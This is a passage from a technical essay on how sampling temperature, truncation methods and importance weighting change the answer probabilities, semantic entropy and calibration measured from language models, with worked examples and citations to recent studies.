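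With a real vocabulary, the order of temperature and cut-off matters most at high temperatures. Roush and colleagues found that when temperature is applied first, the median number of tokens kept by a top-p of 0.9 grew from 2 at $T = 1$ to about 90,000 at $T = 2$, while the median kept by a min-p of 0.1 grew from 1 to 14. At ordinary temperatures the order matters much less, at least for accuracy. When La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, reversed the order for seven models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points.

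Some newer cut-offs keep the same tokens at every temperature by working on the scores instead of the probabilities. *Top-nσ* (2024) keeps every token whose score lies within $n$ standard deviations of the highest score. Dividing all the scores by $T$ scales the gaps between them and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the same tokens survive. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) gets the same result by looking for a sharp drop in the sorted scores. With both methods, temperature redistributes probability among the surviving tokens, so the cluster probabilities still depend on it.

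In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a cut-off more than doubled the probability of a meaning in a real model. They asked for the next word after a sentence about rainbows that ends "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". At $T = 1$, "light" had a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At $T = 3$, these became 34.4% and 8.1%. If we count the two words as one meaning, its probability fell from 99.6% to 42.5%. Top-p raised it to 47.2%, and min-p raised it to 100%. Min-p removed every word with less than a tenth of the probability of "light", and the next candidate, "water", was just below that threshold at 3.4%.

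### The tail as smoothing noise

The raw distribution might itself be distorted, in which case truncation could be a repair rather than the distortion it has seemed so far. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) make the best case for this in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*.

Their argument starts from how language models learn. During training, a model incurs a loss of $-\ln p$ for each word that actually comes next, where $p$ is the probability it gave that word. The loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Unless a model can tell exactly which words are impossible in a context, it does best to give every word a little probability as insurance. Hewitt and colleagues therefore describe the model's next-word distribution as a mixture:

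$$P_\theta = \lambda P^* + (1 - \lambda)\,Q$$

Here $P^*$ is the true distribution of text in that context, $Q$ is a nearly uniform smoothing distribution over the whole vocabulary, and $\lambda$ is a weight close to 1 that varies with the context.

Suppose the true probabilities of two words are 0.7 and 0.3, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. The model then gives them about 0.63 and 0.27 and spreads the remaining 0.10 over tens of thousands of other words. Removing those words and rescaling the two that remain restores 0.7 and 0.3. On this view, the 0.10 reflects the loss function and carries no information about the question, so 0.7 is a better estimate of the model's credence than 0.63.

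The chance of drawing a noise word also grows with the length of the answer. If 1% of the probability at each step were noise, about 10% of ten-word answers and 63% of hundred-word answers would contain at least one noise word. One such word can spoil everything after it. Hewitt and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. After smoothing, the model produced nonsense as soon as it drew a word that had not appeared in that position in its training data. They also cite results for GPT-2 large on MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely generated text resembles human text. Unmodified sampling scored 0.845 and top-p scored 0.936.

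Hewitt and colleagues wanted better text and don't discuss credences, so applying their argument to cluster probabilities extends it. They assume that every word's probability under $Q$ lies within a small factor, $1 \pm \delta$, of $1/V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, and that $\lambda$ never falls below some constant $\bar\lambda$, for which they suggest 0.8 as an example. They also assume less smoothing in contexts where many words are plausible, based on the idea that models estimate such contexts better, which they call probably their "most tenuous assumption".

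These assumptions imply a limit on how probable a pure noise word can be:

$$P_\theta(\text{noise word}) \le \frac{(1 + \delta)(1 - \bar\lambda)}{V}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000, $\bar\lambda = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is about 4 in a million. Any token above it must be a real option. Each of B's ten tokens has a probability of 0.05, more than ten thousand times the limit, so none of them can be noise. The best argument for truncation therefore justifies only a very low threshold, and counts against the three cut-offs that took probability from B.

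Hewitt and colleagues criticise top-p on the same grounds. After the word "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so a top-p of 0.95 removes every other continuation. Their method, η-sampling, removes a token only if its probability is below both a fixed threshold $\epsilon$ and a second threshold, $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,e^{-h}$, where $h$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution. With $\epsilon = 0.0009$, the two thresholds in the example are 0.0009 and 0.0047, so η-sampling keeps all of B's tokens and B's share stays at 0.50. But η-sampling can still penalise an answer for having many phrasings. It would remove all of B's tokens if B's probability were spread evenly over 2,000 of them.

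The main objection to cut-offs is that they also remove alternatives that are rare but real. A real option can have an arbitrarily small probability, so no threshold separates all the real options from the noise. Hewitt and colleagues accept this because their method gives priority to keeping nonsense out, but they warn that cut-offs may stop models from mentioning topics and names that are already rare. This may be a good trade-off for generating text, but it is a poor one for measuring credence, because a credence of exactly zero means treating something as impossible, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise it.

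One of their tests shows that a cut-off can improve answers while making the probabilities worse as credences. They gave GPT-2 large a prompt that called for the capital of a country. Top-p allowed only the correct capital, while η-sampling also allowed words that didn't fit the pattern. They suggest that top-p may therefore be better for answering questions. But top-p raises the leading answer's probability to 1 whenever it is above the cut-off, whether or not the answer is correct.

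La Rosa's results indirectly measure how much noise the raw distribution contains. When answers are random samples, average accuracy estimates the average probability of a correct answer, so truncation would raise accuracy noticeably if the tail were taking much probability from correct answers. On six models whose accuracy held up well at higher temperatures, the largest gain from any cut-off at temperature 0.7 or 1.0 was 3.3 percentage points, with an upper confidence bound of 9.0. Llama-3.1-8B, which had already lost accuracy at 1.0, gained about 11 points from two of the cut-offs. Most of these models therefore had little noise to remove at $T = 1$, though an average can hide larger shifts on individual questions.

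### Weighting samples back to the raw distribution

The sampler that draws the answers need not match the distribution a researcher wants to estimate. Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the sampler produces string $s$, and $p(s)$ its raw probability. Importance sampling, the correction used earlier in the interjection example, gives each sample a weight of $p/q$. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, write the estimate for a cluster $c$ as

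$$\hat{P}(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s_n \in c]\,\frac{p(s_n \mid x)}{q(s_n \mid x)}, \qquad s_n \sim q$$

where $N$ is the number of samples and $\mathbb{1}[s_n \in c]$ is 1 if sample $n$ belongs to the cluster and 0 otherwise. Strings that the sampler produces too often count for less, and strings that it produces too rarely count for more.

If we sample 100 answers to the A-or-B question at $T = 2$ with no cut-off, A has a probability of 0.24 and each of B's tokens 0.076, so we expect 24 answers of A and 76 of B. Each A gets a weight of 0.5/0.24 = 2.08, and each B a weight of 0.05/0.076 = 0.66. Both weighted totals are 50, which gives each answer its raw probability of 0.50.

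The same correction works on average for samples drawn at $T = 0.5$, but it is much noisier. There, A has a probability of 0.91, and each B counts ten times as much as each A. In a set of ten answers, B fails to appear 39% of the time, and the estimate for B is then 0. If B appears once, the estimate is 0.53, and if it appears twice, 0.71. (These figures divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, a common variant that keeps estimates between 0 and 1.)

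The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of a sample, measures this loss of precision. It is roughly the number of unweighted samples that would be equally informative. In this example, 100 samples are as informative as about 73 unweighted ones if drawn at $T = 2$, but only 33 if drawn at $T = 0.5$. For single tokens, a temperature that is too high is safer than one that is too low.

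Longer answers are harder to correct because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each of 20 tokens independently reduced the effective sample size to 73%, about 0.2% of it would remain ($0.73^{20}$). Real answers contain many nearly certain tokens, which reduce it less, but samples drawn at high temperature also contain more nonsense.

### What weighting cannot recover

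Aichberger and colleagues state that importance sampling works well only if the sampler gives probability to everything that has substantial probability under the target. A cut-off breaks this condition because the sampler can't produce the strings that the cut-off removes, so they never receive a weight.

With a top-p of 0.9 at $T = 1$, each surviving token in the example has a weight of exactly 0.9. The formula gives A a probability of 0.50 and B 0.40. The missing 0.10 is the raw probability that top-p removed. The formula doesn't show which meanings it belongs to, so A could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.60 and B from 0.40 to 0.50. If we divide by the sum of the weights, the missing amount no longer appears, because the equal weights cancel and leave the uncorrected 0.56 and 0.44.

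For a one-token answer, the full list of token probabilities would show which answers the missing 0.10 belongs to. In a longer answer, a removed token could lead to many different continuations, and someone would have to generate them to find out what the resulting answers mean.

We can estimate the cluster probabilities under any cut-off from raw samples and their token probabilities, by giving a weight of zero to every string that contains a removed token and rescaling the others. We can't recover the raw distribution from truncated samples alone, so saving raw samples lets researchers study both distributions later.

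Someone who sees only the text has neither $p$ nor $q$. If the temperature $T$ is known and there is no cut-off, they could in principle estimate the probabilities at temperature 1 by counting how often each token follows each opening, raising these frequencies to the power $T$ and rescaling them. But with ten or fifty samples, most openings longer than a few tokens occur only once. The method also can't be used when a service hides its settings.

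### Samplers that search for new meanings

Since weights can correct for the sampler, researchers can design samplers to find answers with different meanings. With ordinary sampling, most draws often repeat one answer in slightly different words.

SDLG, a method by Aichberger and colleagues, starts from one complete answer and searches for the single token whose replacement would most change the meaning. It gives an entailment classifier two copies of the answer and calculates how each token would have to change for the pair to count as a contradiction. It then ranks replacements by three scores: how much the original token contributes to the meaning, how well the new token would change that meaning, and how probable the new token is under the language model. SDLG keeps the text before the replaced token, inserts the new one, and has the language model write the rest.

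In one illustration of SDLG, the question is who proposed the theory of relativity, and the method replaces "Einstein" in "Albert Einstein did" with "Schweitzer". An unsure model might go on to credit Schweitzer, while a confident one might write "Albert Schweitzer didn't, but Albert Einstein did". That answer has the same meaning as the original, so it adds no uncertainty.

The weight for such an answer is the raw probability of the inserted token. If the model gave "Schweitzer" a probability of 0.01 at that point, the forced answer counts as one hundredth of an ordinary sample. These weights recover the raw cluster probabilities exactly only if SDLG would have replaced the token at the same position however the original answer had continued. Aichberger and colleagues call this a strong assumption that needs further work.

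On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, ten answers from SDLG contained 74% more meanings than ten from ordinary sampling at its best temperature. With a 30-billion-parameter model, AUROC for detecting errors rose from 0.864 to 0.927 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but only from 0.767 to 0.768 on CoQA. AUROC measures ranking, so these results don't show whether the weighted probabilities are accurate.

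Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, change the next-token probabilities throughout the answer. Their sampler uses

$$\ln \tilde{q}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \lambda \max_{s \in S} E(y_{\le t}, s)$$

and then rescales. Here $S$ is the set of answers already drawn, and $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of the penalty. $E$ measures how similar in meaning the unfinished answer is to an earlier one, as the average probability of entailment in the two directions. Classifiers of this kind normally expect complete sentences, so Park and Cho trained one further on sentences cut off at random points.

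The penalty makes repeated meanings less likely but never impossible, so the weights $p/q$ can still correct for it. This requires scoring the whole vocabulary. Park and Cho also mention a faster version that considers only the $k$ most probable tokens, which would again make some strings impossible.

They tested the method with 16 answers per question and gave the samples from every competing method the same weighting. For LLaMA 3 8B, AUROC rose from 0.68 with ordinary sampling to 0.77 on CoQA, and from 0.79 to 0.84 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. Only raising the temperature to 2 improved AUROC to 0.72 on CoQA but lowered it to 0.70 on TriviaQA, even with the correction. The effective sample size stayed above 40% of the number of answers, so 16 steered answers were worth more than six ordinary ones by that measure. The method has to draw its answers one after another, because each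 depends on those before it.

### When draws and log-probabilities come from different temperatures

Importance weighting requires each string's probability under two distributions, but software often reports only one. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) reports that vLLM and OpenAI's API typically return log-probabilities calculated at $T = 1$, whatever temperature was used to select the tokens. At any other temperature, these are not the probabilities the sampler used.

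The reported values supply the numerator of the weight, $p(s)$. Computing the denominator, $q(s)$, requires tempering the whole next-token distribution at each step, but OpenAI's interface shows at most 20 candidates per token. These are usually enough at temperatures below 1, because tempering shrinks the unseen tail further. They may not be enough above 1, where the unseen tokens could outweigh the visible ones. In tests on Mistral-Small, Moslonka and colleagues found that the tokens outside the top ten typically held less than 0.0001 of the probability. If 0.0001 were spread evenly over the model's roughly 131,000 tokens, then at $T = 2$ the tail would have a total weight of about 3.6 before rescaling, compared with 1 for a nearly certain leading token.

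Many studies of semantic entropy don't use importance weights at all. They draw answers at some temperature and then weight each one by its likelihood. If the software reports that likelihood at $T = 1$, the result is a hybrid in which each cluster receives a share proportional to

$$\sum_{s \in c} q_T(s)\,p(s)$$

where $q_T$ is the distribution at the sampling temperature. This hybrid counts a string's probability twice, once through how often the string appears and once through its weight. For single-token answers, $q_T$ is proportional to $p^{1/T}$, so the product is proportional to $p^{1 + 1/T}$. That is the same as sampling at a temperature of $T/(1 + T)$ and counting.

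Drawing at $T = 1$ and weighting by likelihoods at $T = 1$ therefore gives the distribution for $T = 0.5$. In the example, this lowers B's share from 0.50 to 0.09. Drawing at $T = 0.5$ with the same weighting gives the distribution for $T = 1/3$, where B's share is about 0.01. For longer answers, length normalisation weakens the effect of the likelihood weighting but doesn't remove it. An estimate of the raw cluster probabilities from draws at $T = 1$ should count every draw equally.

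Another way to avoid the double counting is to use the sampler only to find strings. Each distinct string enters the sum once, with its raw probability, however often it was drawn. Aichberger and colleagues show that this fits the importance-sampling formula if $q$ is the observed frequency of each string. In a simulation with four strings, this estimate was more biased than the one from counting when there were few samples, but its variance fell much faster. With enough samples to find every string, it gives the exact cluster probability, provided the sampler cuts off no strings and the likelihoods are not length-normalised.

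A small sample can act as a cut-off even when the sampler has none, again biasing the result against meanings with many phrasings. In the example, ten raw samples will almost certainly include A's one token but only about four of B's ten. Those four give B a total of 0.2 against A's 0.5, so B's share is about 0.29, the same as under top-k with $k = 5$.

Moslonka and colleagues see the fixed reporting temperature as an advantage. Their score averages the entropy of the next-token distributions along a single answer, and they argue that it measures the model's intrinsic hesitation whatever temperature the user chooses. But the sampling temperature still affects which distributions enter the average. In the earlier example with interjections, the model is unsure of the city after "Hmm" but certain after "Aha". Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes "Hmm" more common, so the average entropy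 for the city rises from 0.62 to 0.71, even though every log-probability is reported at $T = 1$. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) found that the choice of deterministic decoding method also changes uncertainty scores.

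## How much do measured results move with the setting?

Changing only the temperature can halve the share of the most common answer. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events, on 296 questions. They drew ten answers per question at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, and used another language model to group the answers by meaning. As the temperature rose, the average share of answers in the largest group fell steadily from 66% to 30%.

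About 37% of individual answers were correct at every temperature up to roughly 1.6, above which accuracy fell. This percentage estimates the average probability of the correct meaning, which therefore stayed about the same up to that temperature, even though the probability of the leading meaning fell considerably. This could happen if a higher temperature lowered the correct meaning's probability on questions the model mostly got right and raised it on questions the model mostly got wrong.

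If we treat the largest cluster's share of the answers as the model's confidence, the model would be badly overconfident at low temperatures and perhaps underconfident at high ones. This comparison is rough, because the largest cluster may be right more often than a single answer. By contrast, another common measure of confidence, the probability the model wrote down for its answer when asked, stayed at about 50% on average at every temperature up to 1.6.

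### Questions that barely respond

The effect is much smaller on some questions. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), a model had to name a single best album. It chose *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of its answers at a temperature of 0.8, 88% at 1.3 and 82% at 2.0, and chose one other album in the rest. If this were a single choice between two tokens, a share of 90% at 0.8 would fall to 71% at 2.0. But the shares are all multiples of 2%, which suggests only 50 answers per temperature, so few that chance could explain both the 8-point drop and the gap between the measured and predicted shares.

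*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compares the ratings that models gave for emotions in Chile, Mexico and the United States at five temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The distributions of ratings barely changed, and higher temperatures mainly affected the format and length of the replies. This is expected when a model is nearly certain of its answer. If one rating has a raw probability of 0.999 and another has 0.001, the first still has 0.97 at $T = 2$. A researcher who studied only such questions would conclude that temperature hardly matters, but would conclude the opposite from hard forecasting questions.

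*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) measures this variation by recording each fact's "breaking temperature", the first tested temperature at which the model's accuracy drops below 0.5. The sampler can choose only among the ten most probable tokens. If the right answer is one token with probability 0.8 and nine wrong tokens share the other 0.2 equally, the right token is 36 times as probable as each wrong one. Its share falls to one half where $36^{1/T} = 9$, at a temperature of 1.63. If a single wrong token had the whole 0.2, the right answer would stay above one half at every temperature. Two facts whose right answers have the same raw probability can therefore have very different breaking temperatures.

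Such shifts also change how many answers count as certain. *HACK* (2025) studies high-certainty hallucinations, with semantic entropy as one measure of certainty. On Mistral models, more wrong answers counted as certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. The paper presents this as evidence that high-certainty hallucinations are not specific to a temperature of 1. They do appear at both settings, but lowering the temperature usually makes answers look more certain, so a temperature above 1 would have been a harder test.

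### The temperature that ranks answers best

Most experiments on temperature measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, and leave the cluster probabilities unreported. This began in 2023 with Kuhn and colleagues, who tested pretrained OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. Raising the temperature made the answers less accurate but more diverse, measured by how little their wording overlapped. AUROC for semantic entropy peaked at a temperature of 0.5, where they judged the two effects to be in balance. It peaked at the same temperature on CoQA, so they suggested that 0.5 might generalise.

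They also pointed out that earlier work had measured string entropy at a temperature of 1.0, which would have made the method look weaker than it was. On CoQA at high temperatures, length-normalised string entropy did better than semantic entropy, so the choice of temperature can change which method ranks higher.

Cecere and colleagues found no single temperature that worked best across models and datasets. They tested four models with between 7 and 40 billion parameters on four datasets, with five answers per question and temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. For Falcon-40B, semantic entropy worked best at 0.6 on TriviaQA but at 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. For Falcon-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the best temperature was 1.0, the highest they tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

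On SVAMP, Falcon-40B reached an AUROC of 0.768 at its best temperature, but only 0.654 at the fixed temperature that had worked best on average for other models and datasets.

None of these optima shows which temperature gives a credible probability. Suppose every question has two possible answers of one token each. Temperature then never changes how the questions rank by the probability of their leading answer, so AUROC calculated from the exact probabilities would be identical at every positive temperature, but AUROC calculated from a finite number of samples would vary. Suppose the leading answer has a raw probability of 0.6 for one question and 0.8 for another. At a temperature of 0.1, five answers to the first question all agree 92% of the time, and five answers to the second practically always agree, so the two questions usually tie. At a temperature of 1, all five agree only 9% of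 the time for the first question and 33% for the second, so the samples distinguish the questions better.

The temperature with the best AUROC therefore depends partly on how many answers the researcher draws, how the answers are phrased and how long they are, as described earlier, and how much nonsense the model produces at high temperatures. A setting can have the best AUROC even when the leading answer's share is far from the proportion of right answers.

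### What a mixture of temperatures estimates

Monte Carlo Temperature, the mixture method of Cecere and colleagues, samples five answers per question, one at each of the temperatures 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0, in random order. It then computes semantic entropy or any other measure from the five answers as if they came from one sampler.

Cecere and colleagues compared the mixture with the best fixed temperature for each combination of model and dataset. On average, across several measures of uncertainty, the mixture's AUROC was 3.77% below that reference. The shortfall was 5.34% for the fixed temperature that did best on average on the other combinations, and 5.85% for a temperature picked at random. Some of the reference's advantage is luck, because Cecere and colleagues chose the best temperature on the same questions they used for the test.

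They describe the mixture as performing statistically as well as the best temperature. But finding no significant difference doesn't show that the two are equal, and individual results varied. For semantic entropy, the mixture scored 0.781 for Falcon-40B on SVAMP, above the reference's 0.768, but 0.754 for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, well below the reference's 0.824.

The share of a meaning among the five answers estimates an average of five cluster probabilities:

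$$P_{\text{mix}}(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} P_{T_k}(c \mid x)$$

This mixture acts like a different temperature on each question, so no single temperature, including the average, reproduces it. Consider again a choice between two tokens. If the leading token has a raw probability of 0.8, its probabilities at the five temperatures are about 1.00, 0.99, 0.93, 0.86 and 0.80, which average 0.91. A fixed temperature of 0.59 would give the same result. If the raw probability is 0.6, the average is 0.73, which corresponds to a fixed temperature of 0.40.

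Someone who believes that one of the five temperatures reveals the model's credence, but has no idea which, should average the probabilities across all five. This would be a reason to use the mixture beyond convenience, but it assumes that such a temperature exists and is on the list. Extending the list to 2.0 would change the average. Using the mixture to rank doubtful answers without tuning doesn't require this assumption.

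### Ranking and calibration can disagree

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, measured both ranking and calibration on an unusual task while varying the temperature. They fed the internal activations of a model trained to keep a word secret to a second model, called an activation oracle, and asked the oracle to name the word. For each of 6,000 cases, they drew twenty answers and used the share that gave the most common word as the confidence.

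They measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more. Zero is perfect. These are the results for four oracles at two temperatures:

| Oracle | Calibration error, $T = 1.0$ | Calibration error, $T = 1.5$ | AUROC, $T = 1.0$ | AUROC, $T = 1.5$ |
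|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.057 | 0.083 | 0.829 | 0.824 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.147 | 0.103 | 0.851 | 0.812 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.177 | 0.054 | 0.724 | 0.748 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.887 | 0.864 |

Raising the temperature improved both calibration and ranking (measured by AUROC) for Gemma-2-9B and worsened both for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3.6-27B, it improved calibration but worsened ranking, and this conflict was sharper over a wider temperature range. Its AUROC was higher at a temperature of 0.5 (0.864) than at 1.5, but its calibration error at 0.5 (0.327) was three times as large.

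The best-calibrated temperature ranged from 1.0 for Qwen3-8B to 2.0 for Qwen3.6-27B. These oracles were right in only 21% to 43% of cases at the two temperatures in the table, so a higher temperature often helped by lowering confidences that were too high. On a task where a model is right 95% of the time, raising the temperature could make it underconfident. Torrielli and colleagues also warn that a method can get a low calibration error by always giving a confidence close to the overall accuracy, which provides no information about individual answers.

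*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports that calibration error also depends on temperature when language models evaluate other models' answers. The error was highest at a temperature of 0 and lowest at 0.7 for most models, and raising the temperature further helped little. If confidence is measured as a share of votes, any judge that makes mistakes will be overconfident at 0, because all its votes agree. Its confidence is then always 1, so its calibration error equals its error rate.

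There is no standard temperature for measuring the share of votes, meaning the fraction of sampled answers that give the same result. *CaliDist* (2026) samples fifteen answers at a temperature of 1.5, so a result that appears twelve times gets a confidence of 0.8. In a choice between two tokens, a token with probability 0.8 at temperature 1.5 would have probability 0.89 at temperature 1 and 0.98 at 0.5. Differences in these confidences between papers may therefore come from the temperatures used.

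Few studies check how much their results change with the setting, partly because doing so can take many more generations. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a large comparison of confidence measures on scientific questions, skipped a full temperature sweep because it would have taken 685,000 generations per temperature "with negligible methodological benefit". The results for the activation oracles give reason to doubt that the benefit is negligible in general.

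### Decoding methods other than temperature

Hashimoto and colleagues compared up to nine deterministic decoding methods, including greedy decoding, without varying the temperature. They scored each output's uncertainty by its negative log-probability or its average next-token entropy. They tested these scores with the prediction–rejection ratio, which compares the quality gained by discarding the most uncertain outputs with that gained by discarding the worst ones. A perfect uncertainty score gets 100.

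With Llama 2 7B Chat on TriviaQA, a change of decoding method greatly changed the size of an uncertainty score but barely affected its usefulness. Contrastive search, which penalises tokens too similar to the preceding text, raised the average negative log-probability from 8.4 under greedy decoding to 17.4, making a typical output about 8,000 times less probable. The prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how well the score identifies poor answers, was almost the same, at 63.7 compared with 63.0 under greedy decoding. Contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's scores, lowered the ratio to 16.0. On translation from German, however, contrastive decoding raised the ratio from 38.7 to 49.3 by one measure of quality.

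In a small additional test, Hashimoto and colleagues tried random sampling at temperatures of 0.8 to 1.2 and with a top-p of 0.9. On TriviaQA the ratios were 63.7 and 61.8, close to the 63.0 for greedy decoding, and they concluded that randomness offers little benefit. But they scored single strings and did not test semantic entropy, so cluster probabilities could have shifted a lot while the ratio stayed stable. The effect of top-p on those probabilities remains largely unmeasured, and in 2025 Cecere and colleagues left it to future work.

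### Where the text starts to break down

Measured results can also change because the model starts writing bad text. In *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) looked for the temperature at which this happens. They plotted the average entropy of the next-token distribution against temperature and found that it rises slowly, then sharply. They call the temperature at which the logarithm of this curve changes from concave to convex the entropy turning point. Beyond it, entropy starts to grow faster than exponentially.

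Raising the temperature flattens every next-token distribution, so some increase in entropy is unavoidable. To separate this effect from changes in the text, Du and colleagues fixed the text to the greedy decoding output and calculated the model's entropy along it at higher temperatures. The entropy stayed low, so most of the jump occurs because sampling leads to passages where the model's next-token predictions are much less certain.

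One explanation for the sudden change is that a bad token makes the next more likely. In a simple model of this, if the chance of a bad token is $p$, it rises to $1 - (1 - p)^\alpha$ after a bad token, with $\alpha$ greater than 1, and falls to $p^\alpha$ after a good one, though never below its starting value. With $\alpha = 2$ and a starting chance of 10%, two bad tokens in a row raise the chance to 34%. A slightly higher temperature can therefore turn occasional errors in a long answer into a run of errors.

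The turning point also predicts a good temperature for majority voting. Du and colleagues tested 13 models on 200 competition mathematics problems, drawing 256 answers per problem at each temperature with a top-k of 20. Accuracy at the turning point was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than at the best temperature in the search. When all the models used the same temperature, the smallest loss was 0.8 points, at 0.7, while the losses at 0.1 and 1.1 were 8.6 and 7.2 points. The turning points ranged from 0.6 to 1.1 and were below 1 for 12 of the 13 models.

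For estimating credences, the turning point is most useful as a warning about high temperatures. As the temperature rises above it, an answer's share depends increasingly on how often the model still reaches that answer after sampling bad tokens. Majority voting reveals little about the probabilities below the turning point, because the vote is correct whenever the right answer is the most common one. One Mistral model fine-tuned for mathematics stayed within two points of its best accuracy at every tested temperature from 0.5 to 1.5, although cluster probabilities can change a great deal over that range.

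### How much of a shift is noise?

With ten answers and a cluster probability around one half, the cluster's share of the answers has a standard error of 0.16. The difference between two such shares, measured at two temperatures, has a standard error of 0.22, so a cluster's probability might not have changed at all even if its count goes from five answers out of ten to eight. Detecting a change from 0.5 to 0.6 on a single question, at about two standard errors, takes roughly 200 answers at each temperature, which is as many as the informal coalescence experiment drew in its second run.

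Averaging over questions removes most of this noise. Over the 296 forecasting questions, the noise adds less than 0.01 to the uncertainty of the average share, so the fall that Sarfati and colleagues observed is far too large to be explained by sampling noise. But ten answers per temperature are too few to measure how the probabilities moved on a particular question, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

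Small samples also introduce a bias that averaging doesn't remove. If two meanings each have a probability of 0.5, one of them will usually get more than five of ten sampled answers by chance. The larger share therefore averages 0.62 with ten answers and 0.56 with fifty. Studies that use the largest share as the model's confidence overstate that confidence, most of all when several meanings are about equally likely.

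Semantic entropy has the opposite bias, because small samples miss rare meanings. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) measured it for GPT-4o on 175 programming problems, keeping the temperature at 1.0 and grouping programs by what they do. Average semantic entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples per problem to 2.23 with thirty, and then grew much more slowly. Two papers could therefore use the same model, questions and temperature and still report very different entropies if they drew different numbers of samples.

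Much larger experiments are possible when a computer can check the answers. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) measures how often Qwen3-8B solves each LiveCodeBench programming problem at different temperatures, using more than 119 million samples. Some of the problems have a peak success rate as low as 0.1%. At that rate, a set of ten samples would contain no correct program 99% of the time. The measured rates give the total probability of all correct programs, but not how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong ones.

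### Marking a different answer from the one sampled

Several of these experiments use one set of answers to calculate confidence and grade a different answer as right or wrong. Cecere and colleagues grade a separate answer drawn at a temperature of 0.1, following the 2024 semantic entropy paper. Kuhn and colleagues grade an answer produced by beam search, which tracks several promising partial answers at once, and calculate entropy from answers produced by plain sampling.

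This is defensible for ranking questions by difficulty. Semantic entropy describes the whole set of answers to a question, and a question that produces scattered answers at one setting may well produce a wrong answer at another. The fixed temperature of 0.1 in Cecere and colleagues' experiments also has an advantage, because the sampling temperatures are all evaluated with the same test.

Measuring confidence at one temperature and grading an answer drawn at another is a problem for calibration, because the confidence may belong to a different answer. In the earlier example, answer A has one phrasing with probability 0.4 and answer B has three with probability 0.2 each. About 60% of samples at temperature 1 will be B, but a single answer drawn at temperature 0.1 will be A more than 99% of the time. Using 0.6 as the confidence in that single answer would therefore usually assign B's probability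 to A.

Torrielli and colleagues grade the most common sampled answer, so the confidence they measure belongs to the answer they grade. But changing the temperature then alters both. For the Qwen3-8B oracle, accuracy fell from 40.2% to 36.7% when the temperature rose from 1.0 to 1.5, so the change in its calibration error reflects worse answers as well as different confidences.

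## Does training make temperature 1 special?

The best argument for temperature 1 starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers score a language model's predictions of text on the raw distribution ($T = 1$) and adjust the network to improve the score. If accurate probabilities get the best score, pretraining has pushed the raw distribution towards accuracy, and any other temperature distorts the result.

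### Why accurate probabilities get the best score

The score is the loss of $-\ln p$ per token introduced earlier, known as the log-loss. Lower is better. Suppose that in some context the next word is "Yes" in a fraction $q$ of all texts and "No" in the rest, and that the model gives "Yes" a probability of $p$. Its average loss is

$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The slope of this function is $(p - q)/(p(1 - p))$, which is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is lowest at $p = q$. If $q$ is 0.80, a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80 has an average loss of 0.500. Setting $T = 0.5$ raises that probability to 0.94 and the loss to 0.615. At $T = 2$, the probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.544.

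The same holds for any number of tokens. The average loss equals the entropy of the true distribution plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, and this divergence is zero only when the two are identical. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper, and Lamb and colleagues describe log-loss as a natural choice for calibration for this reason. Counting correct guesses is not strictly proper, because a model would score highest by giving the most likely token a probability of 1, as greedy decoding does.

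The log-loss of a string is the sum of the log-losses of its tokens, so if a model's next-token probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the training text, its string probabilities do too. Adding up the probabilities of the strings in a meaning cluster then gives that cluster's frequency in the training text.

The number 1 is a convention. If developers had halved all the scores before computing the loss, a sampler working from the original scores would need $T = 2$ to reproduce the distribution they trained. The argument therefore supports the distribution used to compute the training loss, whatever temperature value produces it.

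### An optimum that no real model reaches

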